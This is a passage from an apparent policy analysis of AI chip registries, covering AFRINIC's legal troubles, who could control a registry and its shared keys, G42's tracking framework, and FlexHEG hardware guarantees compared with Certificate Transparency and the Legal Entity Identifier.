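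AFRINIC has been working again since then, but its legal position is still insecure. It held a public policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026, and its board chairman took part, according to ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*. The receiver was still acting in late October, almost a year after the date AFRINIC (2025) gave for a hearing on ending the receivership. The winding-up petition is also still undecided. Vitus reports that the court has reinstated it and should hear it in February 2027, but his source for the date is an unnamed judge, and he found no published order setting it.

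ICANN joined the winding-up case after the court gave it permission on 14 May 2026, according to CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived*. An ICANN spokesperson said the addresses are not AFRINIC's assets, so a liquidator could not distribute them, according to Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*. Also on 14 May, the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation, after LARUS claimed court backing for its leasing business, a claim AFRINIC (2026) calls false. The order did not decide who is entitled to the addresses.

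The parties even disagree about AFRINIC's list of members. A court order of 11 June 2025 told AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation to its company register, but eight days later a judge described the company as simply a "resource member", one that holds addresses. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that Cloud Innovation appeared in the Mauritian companies register with an entry dated 9 October 2026. The receiver demanded its removal on 29 October. The entry could affect who may vote and appoint directors. Nkosi draws heavily on Cloud Innovation's documents but also sets out AFRINIC's position.

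AFRINIC's staff kept the registry running during the lawsuits, and Robles-Garay thanked them in *NRO Announcement on AFRINIC* on behalf of the five RIRs' joint body. The lawsuits mainly stopped AFRINIC from electing a board, settling policy and enforcing its contracts. This would do more harm to a chip registry, because chip records go out of date with every sale, whereas existing address records stay useful for years if little changes. A chip registry that could not enforce its reporting rules would lose track of the chips most likely to go missing.

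### What a chip registry could borrow

Delegation is the easiest feature to copy. A national registry could act as a regional Internet registry does, and large cloud companies could maintain the detailed entries for their own sites, as local registries do. A central body would need to know only which national registry was responsible for each chip. China could then keep its own list without letting an American agency edit it. The other members would still need a way to check that list, such as inspections like those used in nuclear accounting.

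The order of steps in an address transfer also suits chips. The receiving registry should open its entry before the sending registry closes the old one, so that a chip in transit is never missing from both registries. An "in transit" label would stop anyone counting it twice. Only part of this is useful for models. A registry can record a new licensee, but it should leave the seller's entry open unless it has good evidence that the seller has deleted every copy.

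RIRs also keep the record but mostly leave its use to others. They do not carry traffic or order other networks to accept a route. A chip registry could likewise record owners and locations, while an export-control agency decided on licences and penalties. AFRINIC got into difficulty where these roles overlapped, because its penalty for misusing addresses was to take them away, along with the member's place in the record. If a chip owner breaks the rules, its entry should stay and show the violation. Deleting it would hide the chips that officials most need to track.

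BTW Media goes further and argues for "thin" registration, in which a registry verifies holders and records transfers but does not judge whether they need the addresses. This would suit the leasing business of BTW Media's owner. Thin registration would not be enough for export control, because officials need to know who uses the chips and in which country. But a chip registry could still leave judgements about that use to another body, with its own appeals, and correct the record only when the facts changed.

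Supporters of an internet-style registry can concede most of these differences and still make a good case. A chip can compute without a registry entry, but it earns money only if somebody rents, finances, insures or repairs it. If cloud customers and lenders required registered chips, as network operators require registered addresses, honest owners would want to be listed and smuggled chips would sell at a discount. The registry could also be useful before it had full coverage, as RPKI was to the networks that joined early, even though routers still accepted routes from those that had not. Most importantly, the RIRs show that rival states can share a record without first settling their political differences.

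This reply is persuasive for commercial cloud companies, which have customers to lose. It is much weaker for a laboratory or an army that buys smuggled chips for its own use, because such a buyer needs no outside customers and may be able to do without a warranty. For those buyers, only a chip that could not run without a current licence, as Representative Foster proposes, would come close to an internet address that other networks will not route to. Requiring licences would also make any disruption to the registry far more dangerous. AFRINIC's members stayed online during the four months when its bank accounts were frozen, but if a chip registry could not renew licences for four months, honest owners' data centres might stop running.

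## Who should control the registry and its keys

A registry that renewed chips' licences could shut down data centres, but even a plain list of owners gives power to whoever runs it. If sellers, lenders and insurers rely on the list, a company whose entry disappears may be unable to buy, finance or resell chips. Four kinds of organisation could plausibly run the registry: the chip maker, a national regulator, a body created by treaty, or an independent non-profit with both companies and governments as members. Published proposals leave many details open, so the answers below are inferences from how such organisations usually work.

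| Question | Chip maker | National regulator | Treaty body | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds and changes entries? | Its staff, from sales records | Companies file, officials approve | Each government, for its own territory | Buyers and sellers file, staff check |
| Who suspends or deletes them? | Its staff, under the sales contract | Officials, under a statute | A council of member states | Staff, under rules the members adopt |
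| Who hears appeals? | The maker, then an arbitrator | A senior official, then perhaps a court | The council, or a tribunal it appoints | An outside panel, then local courts |
| Who pays? | Chip buyers, through the price | Taxpayers | Member states | Registrants, through fees |
| Who is liable for errors? | The maker, up to a contractual cap | The state, if the law allows claims | Usually nobody, because of legal immunity | The non-profit, up to a small cap |
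| How might it fail? | A new owner acquires the keys | A new government changes the rules | Members leave or stop paying | A court freezes its accounts |

### The chip maker

Nvidia could run a registry of its own chips sooner and more cheaply than anyone else. It puts the signing key in each chip, knows the first buyer and hears from later owners when they need repairs or new firmware. It would need no new law to do this, and it already plans to make some foreign customers enrol in Fleet Intelligence. It also has a commercial reason to protect its root key, because customers who use confidential computing rely on that key.

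Nvidia would be checking up on the companies that pay it. It earns money from a chip even if the chip is later diverted, and a public finding of diversion would embarrass the company and might cost it future licences. Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared the US commerce secretary's view that American companies should sell chips to China, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). A government that relied on Nvidia's keys would also want to know how well they were protected against pressure on senior staff, and only Nvidia could tell it.

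If Nvidia suspended a cloud company, the company would have to complain to the same supplier that decides its next delivery. The US government could also order Nvidia to stop vouching for a foreign customer's chips, and Nvidia would have to obey even if that broke its contract with the customer. Bankruptcy looks unlikely for Nvidia but less so for smaller chip makers, whose creditors could sell the root key with the company's other assets. To prepare for bankruptcy, a chip maker could deposit its records with a third party and, while people still trust its key, use that key to approve a successor's.

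### A national regulator

Only a government can compel an unwilling owner to answer questions, search its premises and punish it for lying. A government can also keep military holdings secret and, unlike a chip company, is answerable to voters. These are strong arguments for giving a regulator some role under any design.

These arguments are weaker for putting a regulator in charge of a record that other countries must trust. BIS (2026) said its November rule on remote access was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End-User programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies in that programme had to keep inventory logs, so the change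 of policy ended one of BIS's few sources of data on chip inventories.

Policy can also change faster than data centre operators can respond. The November rule lets companies with US headquarters receive chips in Malaysia and four other countries without a licence. WGCU reports that a day after the rule took effect, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. It is also unclear who must report the chips. Katten says that the exempt recipients must report every month, while Morrison Foerster puts the duty on whoever exports or transfers the chips. If each side left the report to the other, chips would be missing from the record and both sides would have a defence for not reporting them.

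Appeals are another weakness. A company that objects to a BIS decision can appeal to the under secretary who heads the agency, but US export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual court review. Foreign registrants also have no vote. Because the regulator also applies sanctions, it may be tempted to punish a blacklisted company by deleting its entries.

### A treaty body

The case for a treaty body is that no single government would own it. Chinese and American officials have little reason to believe each other's lists of chips, but both might accept a count by inspectors they had jointly appointed. Most proposals borrow from the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's plan for the United Nations to convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, with immediate talks between the United States and China and a first version by 2028.

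Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the tracking of chips. Both countries could also gather their own evidence, so neither would have to rely solely on the technical body's findings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many university laboratories.

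Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can act quickly. But if each of two members has a veto, the council cannot act when they disagree, including about whether one of them has cheated. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would have to account for their chips to a council on which neither had a seat. Scher and colleagues say more states could join, and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

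The IAEA's record is mixed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates its legitimacy as adequate and its accountability as strong, because inspectors measure physical things, but calls its ability to correct problems "strained". The agency cannot compel a state to change its behaviour. Its findings go into a political process that the great powers dominate, and the states that cause most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections. A chip agency would inherit these weaknesses, but its inspectors, like the IAEA's, could count objects without being as capable as the party they inspect. Judging what another country's AI can do is much harder, so a treaty body should probably start with chips and leave models until later.

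Governments could also cooperate without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Under a similar arrangement, each country would run its own registry and the others would review how well it worked. This would be quicker to set up than a treaty, but criticism from peers has little effect on a government that doesn't mind it.

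### A non-profit with several classes of member

A non-profit would not sell chips or impose sanctions, so it would have less reason than the others to distort the record. Suppose it has a board of 12, with three seats each for chip makers, chip owners, governments, and those who rely on the record, such as lenders, cloud customers and researchers. Each class elects its own members, and deleting an entry takes seven votes, so members of at least three classes must agree. An owner that set up 100 shell companies could win at most three seats, whereas it might control the board if every registrant had an equal vote.

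Dividing board seats into classes protects less well against pressure from a government. Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies are all American, so people subject to US law could fill most of the company seats as well as a government seat. Even a board that looked diverse might then give in to pressure from the US government. Capping the number of directors from any one country would help, though the chip makers would object that it gave away control of records about their own products.

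The courts of the non-profit's host country could also freeze its accounts, as happened to AFRINIC, or sanctions could forbid it to serve a registrant. The non-profit should negotiate an exemption for record-keeping before it opens, because the host country will have less reason to grant one later. A standby operator in another country would limit the damage from bankruptcy if it had a daily copy of the records and advance authority to take over. That copy would also be worth stealing, so it would need the same security as the original.

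### Which jobs to keep apart

Choosing among the four kinds of controller is easier if no single body has to do everything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* separates rule-setting, enforcement and verification, which it compares to writing a tax code, withholding tax from wages and auditing returns. The work of running a chip registry divides slightly differently, into certifying identity, keeping the record, inspecting and punishing violations.

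The chip's maker has to certify its identity, because only the factory can put a key inside the chip and vouch for it from the start. The maker should not also decide who owns the chip years later, when it may be in a commercial dispute with the owner. The record-keeper can safely compare documents and ask questions, but if it also runs the physical inspections, inspectors who find wrong entries will be reporting their own colleagues' mistakes. A government should impose the penalties, because fines need legal authority and registrants will tell the record-keeper more if it can't fine them.

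Supporters of a single agency can reply that information gets lost between offices. They are right about the risk. In Malaysia, several organisations held records of Megaspeed's equipment and nobody put them together. A registry can reduce the risk by sharing records automatically and setting deadlines. Suppose inspectors in Johor find only 940 of the 1,000 chips that a cloud company has registered:

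1. The inspectors send their finding to the record-keeper and the company on the same day.
2. The record-keeper marks the 60 missing chips as disputed but deletes nothing.
3. The company has 14 days to produce repair records, a buyer's confirmation or the chips.
4. If it disagrees with the result, a panel from outside the registry hears the case within 30 days and can order a correction.
5. The government decides separately whether to impose a penalty, which the company can challenge in court.

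Meanwhile, the other 940 entries stay in good standing, which matters for liability. If the record-keeper had wrongly suspended all 1,000 chips for three days, and each normally earned $2 an hour, the company would have lost $144,000. A similar mistake over 100,000 chips would cost $14.4 million, enough to bankrupt a small non-profit. An annual levy of 50 cents per chip on, say, five million registered chips would raise $2.5 million a year for compensation. This would easily cover the smaller loss but not the larger one, so the fund would need insurance and a limit on each claim. Registrants would still be better off than under a liability cap of a few months' fees.

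### Sharing the keys

Whoever runs the registry, nobody should be able to change the most important entries alone. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and relying parties accept a change only if at least three have signed it. If a thief has a 0.1 chance of compromising any one holder, and each success is independent of the others, the chance of getting three or more is:

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

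The first term is the chance of compromising exactly three of the five holders, counting all ten possible groups of three. The other terms are the chances of compromising exactly four and all five. With a single holder, the chance of forgery would be 0.1, so sharing the keys makes forgery about 12 times less likely.

The same rule makes it easier to block a genuine change. If three holders refuse to sign, the remaining two cannot approve it. The last column shows the probability of such a block if each holder independently has a 0.1 probability of being unwilling or unable to sign.

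| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance of a forgery | Refusals that block every action | Chance of a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 3 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.41 |

No single signature threshold suits every action. A mistaken note that a chip is in dispute is easy to undo, so one signature could be enough, provided the note expires after two weeks unless two more key holders confirm it. Replacing the registry's trust anchor could do lasting harm and is seldom urgent, so it might need four signatures.

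All these figures assume that the holders are independent. If three of the five answer to one government, and there is a 0.1 chance that it orders them to sign, the chance of a forgery goes back up to 0.1 and the other two holders add no protection. If only two answer to one government, the chance is about 0.028, still more than three times the original figure. Putting the keys in five cities or five companies does not help if one court order can reach them all.

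Rivals would therefore bargain hard over who held the keys. For example, the United States and China could each appoint two holders and choose the fifth together. If three signatures were enough, either country could act against the other's wishes by winning over the fifth holder, who would come under intense pressure. If four were required, each country would have a veto. Governments would probably insist on the veto for deletions but accept three signatures for routine additions, because blocking them would leave the record out of date.

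Several key holders could share control of a registry's records using ordinary signing software. Each holder's signature should ideally stay visible, since some methods combine the signatures into one that doesn't show who took part. Sharing control of the chips is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal under which certain training runs would need approval from all or most of a group of governments. The paper rates this kind of control as speculative and notes that nobody has implemented a detailed design.

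### What a blockchain would add

Even five honest key holders will sign a false entry if they all rely on the same forged invoice. A blockchain is a shared ledger whose operators each keep a copy and follow common rules for agreeing on the next entry, and it has the same limitation. In the Gigabyte case, it would have preserved the customer's assurance whether or not the assurance was true.

A blockchain does offer agreement on the order of events. If a seller promised the same chip to two buyers, the operators would accept whichever transfer came first and reject the other, and no single operator could quietly reverse that decision. This might suit registries that share a list but refuse to let any one of them run it. They would still have to decide who may operate a copy of the ledger, and the politics of that choice would be much the same as for choosing key holders. A government that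 controlled enough operators could block or rewrite entries.

A transparency log with independent witnesses makes deletions and changes detectable, and one accountable record-keeper can reject a double sale. This arrangement is simpler than a public blockchain and probably enough for most registries. A public blockchain could also let competitors watch transfers and work out who was building a cluster, even if the owners used code names. Under either system, the record-keeper should add a correction beside the mistaken entry and show readers the corrected version first, so that a wrongly accused owner doesn't have to explain an old error to every new lender.

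### Who can read the record

Tiered access to the registry is a compromise. Outsiders would find it hard to trust a record they cannot see, but a fully public one would give thieves and foreign armies a list of targets.

| Reader | What they could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether a given serial number is registered, disputed or reported stolen, and national totals if the government agrees | Owners, addresses and individual holdings |
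| Regulator | Full entries for chips and companies in its jurisdiction | Full entries for other countries |
| Inspector | Entries for the site under inspection, until the case closes | Other sites and customers' data |
| Foreign government | Totals and sample results set out in an agreement, and answers about specific suspect chips | The full list |

Someone buying second-hand chips could use the public tier to check for a theft report before paying. The registry would need to limit the number of searches, or a competitor could try every possible serial number and count the matches.

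An owner can also prove some things without handing over its inventory. The cloud company described earlier, where inspectors counted 48,260 chips, could arrange its entries in a hash tree like the one in a transparency log and give a foreign government only the root digest. The government would then pick chips at random, and the company would disclose those entries with proof that they were in the tree when it gave the digest. Each proof would need about 16 digests, or 512 bytes. If the entries were in numerical order, the company could also show that a chip found in Shanghai was not on its list by disclosing the two neighboring entries between which the chip's number would fall.

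Publishing a plain digest of each serial number would not keep the numbers secret. If the format allowed ten billion serial numbers, a graphics card could hash them all in minutes and see which ones matched the published digests. The company would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. It could use a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that its chips total less than 12 million TPP without revealing the data behind that claim.

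These methods prove things only about the list, so somebody with wider access still has to compare the total with the sellers' records. Location checks involve a similar choice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that remote checks are less intrusive than inspections but depend on the chip's key staying secret.

### G42's offer to the United States

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has proposed giving a foreign government far more than a root digest. In February 2026 it announced plans to develop an "assurance compute framework" for American chips. Its main element is a "common operating picture", a continuous view of where the chips are, who controls them and what they are authorised to be used for. G42 also plans to track use of its clusters by the token. The chips would sit in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, where staff are screened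 and the company logs access.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the plan was a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy. According to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, Helberg said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly.

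It is less clear how much of this exists. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system in the present tense, with cryptographic tracking of every token and workload. But Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department said after a meeting in March that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, although the Regulated Technology Environment was already in operation. The embassy's description is therefore better evidence of what the UAE has promised than of what the US government can see.

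G42 had good reasons to volunteer. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the company was stressing its "gold-standard" security while negotiations over further licences for Nvidia's best chips were stalled. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips. G42 can withdraw its offer, but doing so could hurt its chances of getting more licences. Its hope for more licences also makes the offer more credible, since G42 has a lot to lose if American officials catch it hiding something.

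The framework has gaps as a model for other countries. G42 would apparently collect and present the data itself, so an outside inspector would need to confirm that the data was complete. The announcement does not specify who would hear complaints from customers the system wrongly flags, or whether "token-level tracking" means counting tokens or recording their content. This matters because the tracking would cover customers who have not volunteered for it. For a hospital in Dubai, a count would show how heavily it used a model, but the content could include patients' records.

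G42 hopes the framework will become a blueprint for other members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the AI supply chain. If ten countries adopted it in this form, the US government could see clusters in all ten, but none of them could see American clusters. Some may accept that in exchange for chips. To be more than an instrument of US export control, a registry would have to give its members the same access to one another's totals.

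### Civil liberties and sovereignty

Civil-liberties objections are strongest against records of use. A list of who owns chips shows little about what anyone does with them, whereas a log of customers and workloads could show which newspaper was analysing leaked documents or which laboratory was close to a discovery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that authoritarian governments could abuse control over access to computing, and that such control could hold back academic and open-source research and help established AI companies shut out competitors. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, although they think the risk is smaller than on the present course.

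A registry can address some privacy concerns by collecting less. It could hold owners and locations, leave workload data with the cloud provider, and require a court order before officials could see that data. An exemption for small holdings would protect most universities and start-ups, though not under the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose. But good design cannot remove the conflict, because an export-control agency wants the same information that a privacy lawyer wants to keep from it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are in tension in technical fixes.

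The sovereignty objection is mostly about who can disable chips. A country that imports all its advanced chips may accept a foreign registry that lists them, but it is less likely to let a foreign body disable the ones in its hospitals and banks. The IAEA offers no precedent for that power, because it cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Keeping the registry separate from any power to disable chips therefore removes the most serious objection. It also removes the registry's most effective tool against smugglers, and officials in Washington may not think the trade-off worthwhile.

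Even a registry with no off-switch could entrench inequality between countries. Countries that design or make chips could set the conditions of sale, while countries with few chips would have little say over the rules. Giving importing countries seats on the board and their own inspectors would make the registry fairer. It might also make the registry more accurate, since Malaysian customs officers, for example, are better placed than officials in Washington to notice chips being shipped out of Johor.

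### What the United States and China have discussed

Talks between Washington and Beijing have not yet produced a public plan for sharing chip records. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

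Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU found no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

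None of these accounts mentions a chip registry, inspections, location checks or shared keys. The United States still imposes chip restrictions on China. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that the new rule had curtailed remote access. China has little reason to open its records to a government that would use them to enforce those limits.

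The incident channel could still be useful to two registries that shared nothing else. If an American chip maker's root key leaked, China's regulator would want to know within hours, because Chinese data centres might be relying on certificates that anyone with the key could forge. Such a warning would not reveal how many chips either country had.

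## Strengthening existing registries or building a new root of trust

Remote checks on an AI chip's identity currently rely ultimately on a root key that the chip's maker controls, so a leaked root key would worry both the United States and China. One response is to keep the makers' keys and build better records around them, which could start in 2027 with chips already in use. The other is to create a new authority with its own keys, and perhaps to put new security hardware in every AI chip. That would take longer, but might give the two governments a record they could rely on without having to trust each other.

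### Joining the records that already exist

Under the first plan, chip makers, licensing offices, customs authorities and model developers would keep their own records but use the same identifiers:

- for a chip, the maker's name, the serial number and, if the chip has its own key, a digest of the public half
- for a company, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that many financial firms already use
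- for a site, a number from the country's data centre registry
- for a model, the digest of the developer's signed manifest

Suppose a cloud company in Johor orders 2,000 chips. The export licence gives the company's legal entity identifier (LEI), the seller's shipping record lists the chips' serial numbers, and the importer repeats them on the customs declaration. If the declaration lists only 1,950, software can immediately identify the missing 50. Without shared identifiers, a clerk has to guess whether two differently spelled company names belong to the same buyer. A developer that later trains a model on the chips can cite their serial numbers in its lineage claim.

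Customs records need the most work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates trade data analysis as usable now, but one of the standard customs codes it mentions, 8542, covers all integrated circuits, including the cheap ones in washing machines. To strengthen these records, importers would have to start declaring serial numbers.

Outside auditors would compare a sample of entries with the chips and the paperwork. Each record-keeper would publish a daily root digest of its files, as a transparency log does, so auditors could detect backdated entries.

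The main obstacle is that US law restricts what officials may disclose from export licence applications. Chip sellers also guard their customer lists. Malaysia could not simply download BIS's files, but it might ask about particular serial numbers, or the two governments could let an auditor they both trust compare the lists.

### Building a new authority

A new authority could certify existing chips by creating its own root key, checking each chip's factory certificate and sales records, and issuing a second certificate for the key already in the chip. APNIC's proof of concept would add a new root to the internet address registries in much the same way. But the chip's key would still be inside hardware that Nvidia designed, so a government that suspected a backdoor would gain little from the second certificate.

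Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are the most developed proposal for removing that dependence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the engineering. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the chip and signs statements about its work. Ideally, the processor's design would be published.

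In one version, the guarantee processor controls the chip's only connection to the outside. A training run would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its chip's declared partners in an approved list.
3. It creates a temporary key and sends it, encrypted, to those partners only. A device outside the list cannot read what the chip sends.
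4. Each chip's outgoing data carries a tally of the operations that went into it.
5. When the run ends, a guarantee processor signs a certificate with the tally.

An official could then learn that a run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations without seeing the model, the data or the code. The joined records show who had the chips but not how many operations each run used.

The tally has to list each chip's operations separately. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000 because it would count the first chip's operations twice. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

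A developer could still cheat by disguising the results of one run as training data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the chips accept only data whose digest was recorded some months earlier. With a three-month wait and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations over successive runs.

The enclosure is less certain. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show marks that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive one detects a break-in and erases the keys, or destroys the chip by discharging a capacitor into it. Both kinds must also let heat out, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices on sale with the top rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. They thought a state could probably break even the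 best enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

Another design scatters thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but no protective enclosure would surround them.

### How soon FlexHEGs could arrive

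FlexHEGs are still at the research stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use at high resolution, which is only one piece of the system. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed FlexHEGs in its "requires R&D" category, which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls them "conceptual hardware modules" and recommends pursuing simpler licensing schemes in parallel.

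Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That date now looks unachievable, so the prospects for deployment depend heavily on whether engineers can adapt chips already in service.

| Change | Possible on existing chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Yes, if the hardware supports attestation | The owner can run other software instead |
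| New firmware | On some, if the maker signs it | A well-timed voltage pulse may defeat the signature check |
| An added or replaced part | On some | An attacker may detach it or feed it false readings |
| Circuits built into the chip | No | Years of design and manufacturing |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part to replace. It already handles traffic between servers, and Amazon installs its own cards in some Nvidia systems. But chips in the same rack can exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. To check that work, the card would have to read the chips' memory, and a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings.

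They think deployment could take two to four years if integration turns out to be easy. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave a more hopeful estimate, that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it. Two years later, that estimate looks optimistic, though it assumed substantial political will.

Building the circuits into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034.

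The second part of that estimate draws on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, chips sold before the change would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. Even 4% could be enough for a prohibited training run if one owner gathered the old chips.

For this reason a FlexHEG system would still need a registry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' and governments' records, followed by a recall of some chips for retrofitting. Inspectors would also need to know where the new devices were, to check them for tampering, and who owned them, to hold someone responsible. Building a new root of trust therefore includes much of the work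 of strengthening existing registries, and joined records would still be useful if governments later chose new hardware.

### Comparing the paths

Entries in italics are judgements. The others come from Petrie and Aarne, or follow directly from the design.

| | Joined records | New authority, existing chips | New authority with FlexHEGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | *One to two years* | *Two to three years* | Two to four years if integration is easy, longer if not |
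| Existing chips covered | *Most, by serial number* | Only chips with their own keys | None if built in, *some if retrofitted* |
| Cost | *Tens of millions of dollars over several years* | *The same, plus a new institution* | $10–100 million for research, plus hardware for every chip |
| Dependence on one company or state | *Heavy, on Nvidia and the US government* | *Heavy on Nvidia, lighter on any one state* | *Light, if several states check the design and the factories* |
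| Acceptability to rivals | *Poor* | *Fair for lists of owners, poor for proof of use* | *Good, if rivals share in the design* |
| Recovery from a stolen key | *Slow, though sales records survive* | *Faster, because a second signature survives* | *Good for one key, very bad if a thief gets enough keys to approve updates* |

The cost of FlexHEG hardware is the least certain figure. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept an extra 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. For a $1 billion data centre, that is $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million respectively. These are guesses about what buyers would tolerate, and the hardware could cost more. The research budget is firmer. The four projects in their plan would take 42 to 82 person-years in total, or more if the researchers attempt sophisticated checks. Joining records would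 be cheap by comparison, but would probably still cost more than the $12 million estimated for the Chip Security Act, because that estimate leaves out Malaysian customs officers and outside auditors.

Recovery from a stolen key depends on who can replace it. The guarantee processors would accept an update only if enough of the approved key holders had signed it, and an update could change the list of holders. If one of five keys leaked, the other holders could sign an update that removed it. But a thief with enough keys could change the rules on every chip at once. Stealing Nvidia's root key would let a thief forge identities but not stop the chips.

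### Certificate Transparency after DigiNotar

The people responsible for web security faced a similar choice in 2011. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for websites' public keys, much as Nvidia vouches for its chips' keys. Browsers trusted hundreds of them, and almost any one could vouch for any site. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Investigators eventually counted more than 500 false certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the Google one. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt that September.

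Google's engineers left the remaining authorities in place, with their keys and customers, and designed a system that puts certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a false one. The system, Certificate Transparency, was published as an experimental standard in June 2013. McCann credits it with pioneering this use of append-only logs.

Adoption of certificate logging depended on the browsers. In 2015 Google's Chrome began requiring log entries for one premium class of certificates. It extended the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple introduced its own requirement that October. Many visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate would then see a warning, so certificate authorities had little choice but to log the certificates they issued. Let's Encrypt, a free authority that logs everything it issues, issued its billionth certificate in February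 2020.

The logs also helped to discipline Symantec, then one of the biggest certificate authorities. In September 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission. After further failures came to light, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in 2018.

This precedent favours strengthening existing records, with two reservations. First, the change took almost seven years, from the breach to Chrome's general rule, even though a few browser makers could impose it by updating their own software. Second, browsers could drop DigiNotar or Symantec because websites could buy certificates elsewhere, whereas a chip registry that stopped trusting Nvidia would lose most of its entries. A log could expose Nvidia's mistakes, but the registry could not credibly threaten to remove the company.

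### The Legal Entity Identifier after the financial crisis

Finance built a new system after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Regulators and trading partners had struggled to add up exposures to the bank's many subsidiaries, partly because each database identified companies differently. G20 leaders backed a global Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in 2011, and a new Swiss foundation, GLEIF, has managed the LEI system since 2014 under the oversight of financial regulators.

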